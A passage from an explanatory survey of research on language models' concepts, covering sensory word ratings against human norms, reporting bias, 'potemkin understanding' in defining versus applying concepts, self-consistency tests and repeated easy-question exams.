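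Chlapanis and colleagues compared models with people but did not compare each model's results across tasks, so they did not repeat the 2023 test of consistency. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that models lack a stable core. Concept representations derived from Llama 3 70B predicted people's similarity judgements, categories and ratings of many features. A model may organise concepts fairly consistently inside, even if its answers don't always reflect this.

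### Ratings of senses and feelings

How well a model matches people also depends on the kind of property. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with two large sets of human word ratings. The Glasgow norms cover features such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. The Lancaster norms cover how much people experience a thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.

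The models received nearly the same instructions as people, with a request to reply only with a number. The researchers then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it:

$$\text{rating}=\sum_{r} r\,p(r)$$

If a model assigns "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, its rating is the probability-weighted average, 4.4, which is more informative than its most probable answer, 4.

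The models' ratings matched people's much less closely for the senses than for the Glasgow features. People rated the taste of "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 on average, while GPT-4o gave it 4.49 and Gemma 2 9B gave it 0.01. Gemma had very likely learned that lemons have a taste, since any recipe collection would show this, so it probably failed to apply that knowledge to the scale.

Most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, so their human ratings on these scales cluster near zero. Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, gives a lot of weight to meaningless differences among these words. The models scored considerably higher on taste and smell with Pearson's correlation, which gives more weight to the few high ratings.

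*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the same order across about 4,400 words and added actions with parts of the body. It tested whether each of four models agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons for features such as emotion and concreteness, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and actions.

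### Missing experience or missing text?

One explanation is that models have no bodies. A person knows a lemon partly by having tasted one, and text may not convey all of that. Xu and colleagues found some support for this in their 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* The correlation between the model's visual ratings and people's was 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, and 0.76 for GPT-4, which had also learned from images. GPT-4 improved most on the features most closely related to sight. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Conde and colleagues found no visual advantage for the models that could process images.

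More recent results cast doubt on whether good ratings require experience. In tests by Chlapanis and colleagues, the leading models' sensory ratings correlated with people's at about 0.84 to 0.89. Many of these models have learned from images, but the text model Qwen3 8B reached 0.81. Qwen3-VL 8B, a version that takes images, reached only 0.30.

Training on ratings alone can also produce a large improvement. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. Its ratings of new words then correlated with people's at above 0.8 for 7 of 11 senses and body parts. Before training, the correlation for sight was −0.08. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words. Ratings can't give a model the experience of seeing or tasting, so the training probably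 taught it to express on the scale what it had already learned from text. Training on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved the ratings, which also suggests that much of the original difficulty was with the rating task.

The other explanation is reporting bias, which Misra and colleagues also considered for COMPS. Writers leave out the obvious, much as people don't list "can breathe" for a dog. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that "green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", because yellow is hardly worth mentioning. RoBERTa accordingly gave green as the usual colour of bananas. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) had found that such early models followed the text more closely than they followed human perception, and did worst on things with only one typical colour.

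Larger text-only models mostly overcame this bias. For things with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appears most often with the thing in books was right 44% of the time. Given five solved examples, the largest GPT-3 was right 82% of the time and Google's PaLM 81%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and attributed nine to ambiguous questions or to the way the dataset was made, so here too the score understates what the model knew.

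Images don't automatically remove reporting bias, because people also write the captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one huge collection describe where things are relative to each other. More data and larger models did not make up for the omission, but asking caption writers to include the missing information did.

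The two explanations are compatible, since a learner without direct experience depends on what others choose to say, and this is true of people too. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the typical colours of animals reflect the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

Neither explanation accounts well for ratings of movement, where newer models still do badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with people's and Claude Opus 4.6's had 0.39, while those of the much smaller Gemma 3 12B reached 0.69. None of these models has a body, and the smaller one is unlikely to have been trained on more text about movement. The result comes from a single scale, so the models may have interpreted the question differently.

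## Defining a concept and then using it

A definition, like a list of properties, can be a poor guide to what else a model can do with a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that seven models defined concepts such as the haiku correctly 94% of the time but often failed to recognise, write or repair examples of them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now obsolete, but the paper's argument about what a test can show applies to any model.

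### Why a short exam works for people

An exam about haiku can include only a few of the countless possible questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few are enough to test people, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one good question exposes it.

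To state this precisely, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that gives 1 to every text it counts as valid and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

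A person who answers all the questions in $S$ correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model could answer them all correctly without understanding it, because the model may interpret the concept in a way no person would. Suppose a model defines the haiku correctly but accepts poems with eight syllables in the middle line. If no person who gave that definition would make that mistake, asking for the definition would be a sound test of people's understanding but not of the model's. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name.

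The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish which questions make up a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly use a single definition, and students can memorise definitions without understanding them. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) quotes a warning from the education writers Wiggins and McTighe about human learners: "Doing something correctly, therefore, is not, by itself, evidence of understanding."

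### Thirty-two concepts, four tasks

The concepts were 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model did four things with them:

- It defined the concept, and the researchers graded the definition.
- It classified examples as true or false instances. For the biases, it judged whether the writers of Reddit posts showed a particular bias, and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists.
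- It generated an example under constraints, for instance one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- It edited an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* opens with a failure by GPT-4o. The model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It was then asked to fill in a blank in a short poem to fit the scheme, but its answer paired "out" with "soft". When the researchers asked whether those two words rhyme, GPT-4o correctly said they don't.

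The researchers counted failures only for concepts that a model had defined correctly. If $a$ is its accuracy on a task and $c$ the accuracy expected from guessing, the failure rate is

$$\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

For classification, $c$ is 0.5, so the formula doubles the share of wrong answers, and a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. For the other two tasks, $c$ is treated as zero, so the rate is the share of failures.

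| Model | Classification, scaled rate | Classifications wrong | Generated examples that failed | Edits that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
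| All seven | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

These failure rates are high for models that could nearly always give the definition, but some of the tasks require more than knowing the concept. One game theory task is to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Checking such a table requires comparing 36 pairs of outcomes. Averaged over the models, 71% of the generated games failed, compared with 16% of the generated examples of biases.

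For biases, the models had much more trouble with classification, where about 35% of their answers were wrong. This is probably because Reddit posts are hard to classify, since models that can write convincing examples of a bias should also be able to recognise one. Whether an anxious boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, and a model that disagreed with two of the three psychologists would be marked wrong.

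Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, who might fail them too. They respond to this concern by printing mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they picked those examples for that purpose. They also simulated longer exams, which a model passed by defining the concept and classifying several examples correctly. A model that passed counted as understanding the concept if it then classified ten more examples correctly. The longer exams improved the results only modestly. However, ten out of ten is a strict standard, which a model with 90% accuracy would meet only 35% of the time.

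### When a model grades its own examples

A model could fail these tasks because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or because it has several ideas that conflict. To find out which, the researchers had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. They then showed each example to the model that wrote it and asked whether the example was an instance of the concept.

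GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its original intention 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 31%. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and even lower for OpenAI's o3-mini, both of which reason at length before they answer. Conflicting ideas therefore can't explain most of R1's failures. In game theory, R1 classified 91% of the examples correctly but failed half of the edits, so it seems to have understood the concepts but had trouble with editing.

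Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automatic method on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, produced a right and a subtly wrong answer to each, and graded both. Its grades differed from the intended ones in 31% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random grading. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each mismatch means the model made a mistake in either writing the answer or grading it.

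One of their own examples suggests otherwise. A Claude model wrote a question about two people, one of whom tells the other, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that they are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. The answer was right, because the brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and the two people, one generation further down, are third cousins. People who know what a third cousin is can also lose count of the generations, so a conflict can come from a slip in counting as well as from a misunderstanding.

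The two methods also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest conflicts on the exam questions but nearly the most on its own examples, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst on the exam questions but well on its own examples. Neither score can be a general measure of how coherent a model's concepts are.

### Lists of properties, written and then checked

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up, covered ten newer models, mostly from 2025, with 12 tests of self-agreement and 491 concepts. The model read a question from an existing test, named the concept that the question depended on, wrote something about that concept, and then, in a separate query, judged what it had written. In the property test, the model listed properties that a concept reliably has. The prompt's example was carbon, with properties such as "has atomic number 6" and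 "is a nonmetal". The model then had to say whether all the properties on its list were reliable.

The table shows the six tests that concern examples and properties. In the last column, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the model wrote | Agreed with itself | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
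| An example with attributes that all hold | 89% | 0.78 |
| An example with at least one false attribute | 96% | 0.91 |
| A list of things that fall under the concept | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |

One doubtful item is enough to fail a whole list. If a model accepted each property 98% of the time, it would accept 89% of six-property lists. The property result is therefore compatible with fairly stable knowledge of individual properties.

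Differences between models may also reflect how strictly they judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 39% of its own lists of true attributes, but it rejected every list in which it had deliberately included a false attribute. A judge that finds fault with nearly every list would produce both results. Mistral Large seems to have been lenient, since it accepted all of its property lists but judged only 28% of its invalid examples to be invalid.

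In all six tests, agreeing means answering "yes", so a bias towards yes raises every score. The earlier experiment avoided this flaw because half of its examples were meant to be false. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

### Consistent models made more of the known mistakes

If a model applies its concepts consistently, it might seem safer to rely on. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this with 215 mistakes that language models had made in medical conversations and that doctors had confirmed, such as failing to follow up on a patient's fainting. They measured how often nine of the models repeated the mistakes connected with each of 49 medical concepts. They then estimated

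$$\text{expected share repeated}=\text{logit}^{-1}(\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2C)$$

where $A$ is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept and $C$ is its self-agreement, adjusted for chance. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The estimate for $\beta_2$ was 1.116, so for the same exam accuracy, an increase of 0.2 in self-agreement went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

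This link held only between models; within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not noticeably more prone to mistakes ($p=0.66$). The comparison therefore rests on nine models, which may differ in many other ways. The link also weakened considerably without one of the 12 tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect that test to doctors' complaints about missing safety warnings. But under their published prompts, a model counts as consistent on this test when it recognizes that the reasoning it wrote is incomplete, and recognizing this should help it avoid leaving out warnings.

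The study gives no good reason to think that consistency causes mistakes, but it confirms that a consistent model can still be wrong.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The most recent evidence on consistency covers the current leading models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 questions that people find easy and three close variants of each, such as the same task with different names or a rearranged picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model is right on four randomly drawn answers to each of the four versions, 16 answers in all. If it answered version $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, the score is

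$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 1/3, because one wrong answer among six leaves five of the 15 possible sets of four all correct.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models had got wrong.

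About 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting mugs. These errors had little to do with concepts, since a model that miscounts mugs may know exactly what a mug is. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure when the questions were text only, and 64% to 89% when they included images. In 8% of the wrong answers, which are more relevant to concepts, a model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

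Four people also answered each of the 136 original questions, without tools, and 9% of their answers were wrong, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that more than one of the four missed. A reviewer attributed all of these errors to the person rather than the question. Nobody asked people the variants or repeated the questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

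### Incoherent concepts or slips?

People disagree about whether gaps like these count against understanding. On one view, understanding a concept means using it coherently. A definition of ABAB is useful because it guides the choice of a rhyme, and GPT-4o's definition evidently did not guide its choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says of the same example that no human who could give the definition would fail this way, and concludes that models' understanding in use is real but uneven. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) adds that models can assert a statement in one context and its negation in another without detecting the conflict. BERT's different answers to singular and plural questions and GPT-3's different similarity maps from different tasks fit the same pattern.

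The case is strongest where a failure is too regular to be an accident. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so when it missed a question once, it usually missed it all four times. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they mostly solved the other three. A person who understood what the four versions have in common would be less likely to fail only one of them so reliably, unless that version was harder to see or read.

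On the opposing view, these are failures of performance, and the underlying competence may be intact. Human students often define a term better than they can apply it, and among the people who took *Humanity's First Exam*, those who left a capital letter out of a list still had the concept of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a failed task proves a capacity absent only if capacities are all-or-nothing, whereas human abilities vary by degree. GPT-4o's ABAB error fits this view well, since the model could recognize that the words didn't rhyme but had filled the blank without checking.

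Any failure can be excused by saying that the model has the underlying competence, so that claim needs evidence besides the failed answer. One kind of evidence is that the model does better when it has more time to reason. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55% by the strict measure on the mathematical and symbolic questions in *Humanity's First Exam* with little reasoning, and 98% with more. On visual questions it improved only from 67% to 70%. The symbolic errors were therefore mostly lapses that the model could avoid, while the visual ones seem to reflect a limit on what it can see.

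More reasoning can also make a model miss a mistake. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had made false, for instance by removing an essential part. In demand paging, a computer loads pages of data into main memory only when a program refers to them. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition that lacked this condition. Its own reasoning included the condition, so it knew the concept but didn't notice the omission. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. The researchers note that some of the omissions would be hard for people to spot as well.

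Current models can at least use some definitions they are given. Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra and two other models, describes a contract question that a model got wrong until it was given the relevant definition. But this task is easier than the ones Mancoridis and colleagues set, because the model doesn't have to recall the definition.

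Inferring a rule and then applying it is harder. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on puzzles built around concepts such as "above and below" and "same and different", with ten test questions for each rule. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, answered at least one question correctly for 93% of the rules but all ten for only 23%. Its average accuracy was between 61% and 66%, depending on the type of concept. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all ten right for only 1% or 2% of the rules. So it seems to have applied some rules reliably and others only sometimes, which a test with one question per rule could not have shown.
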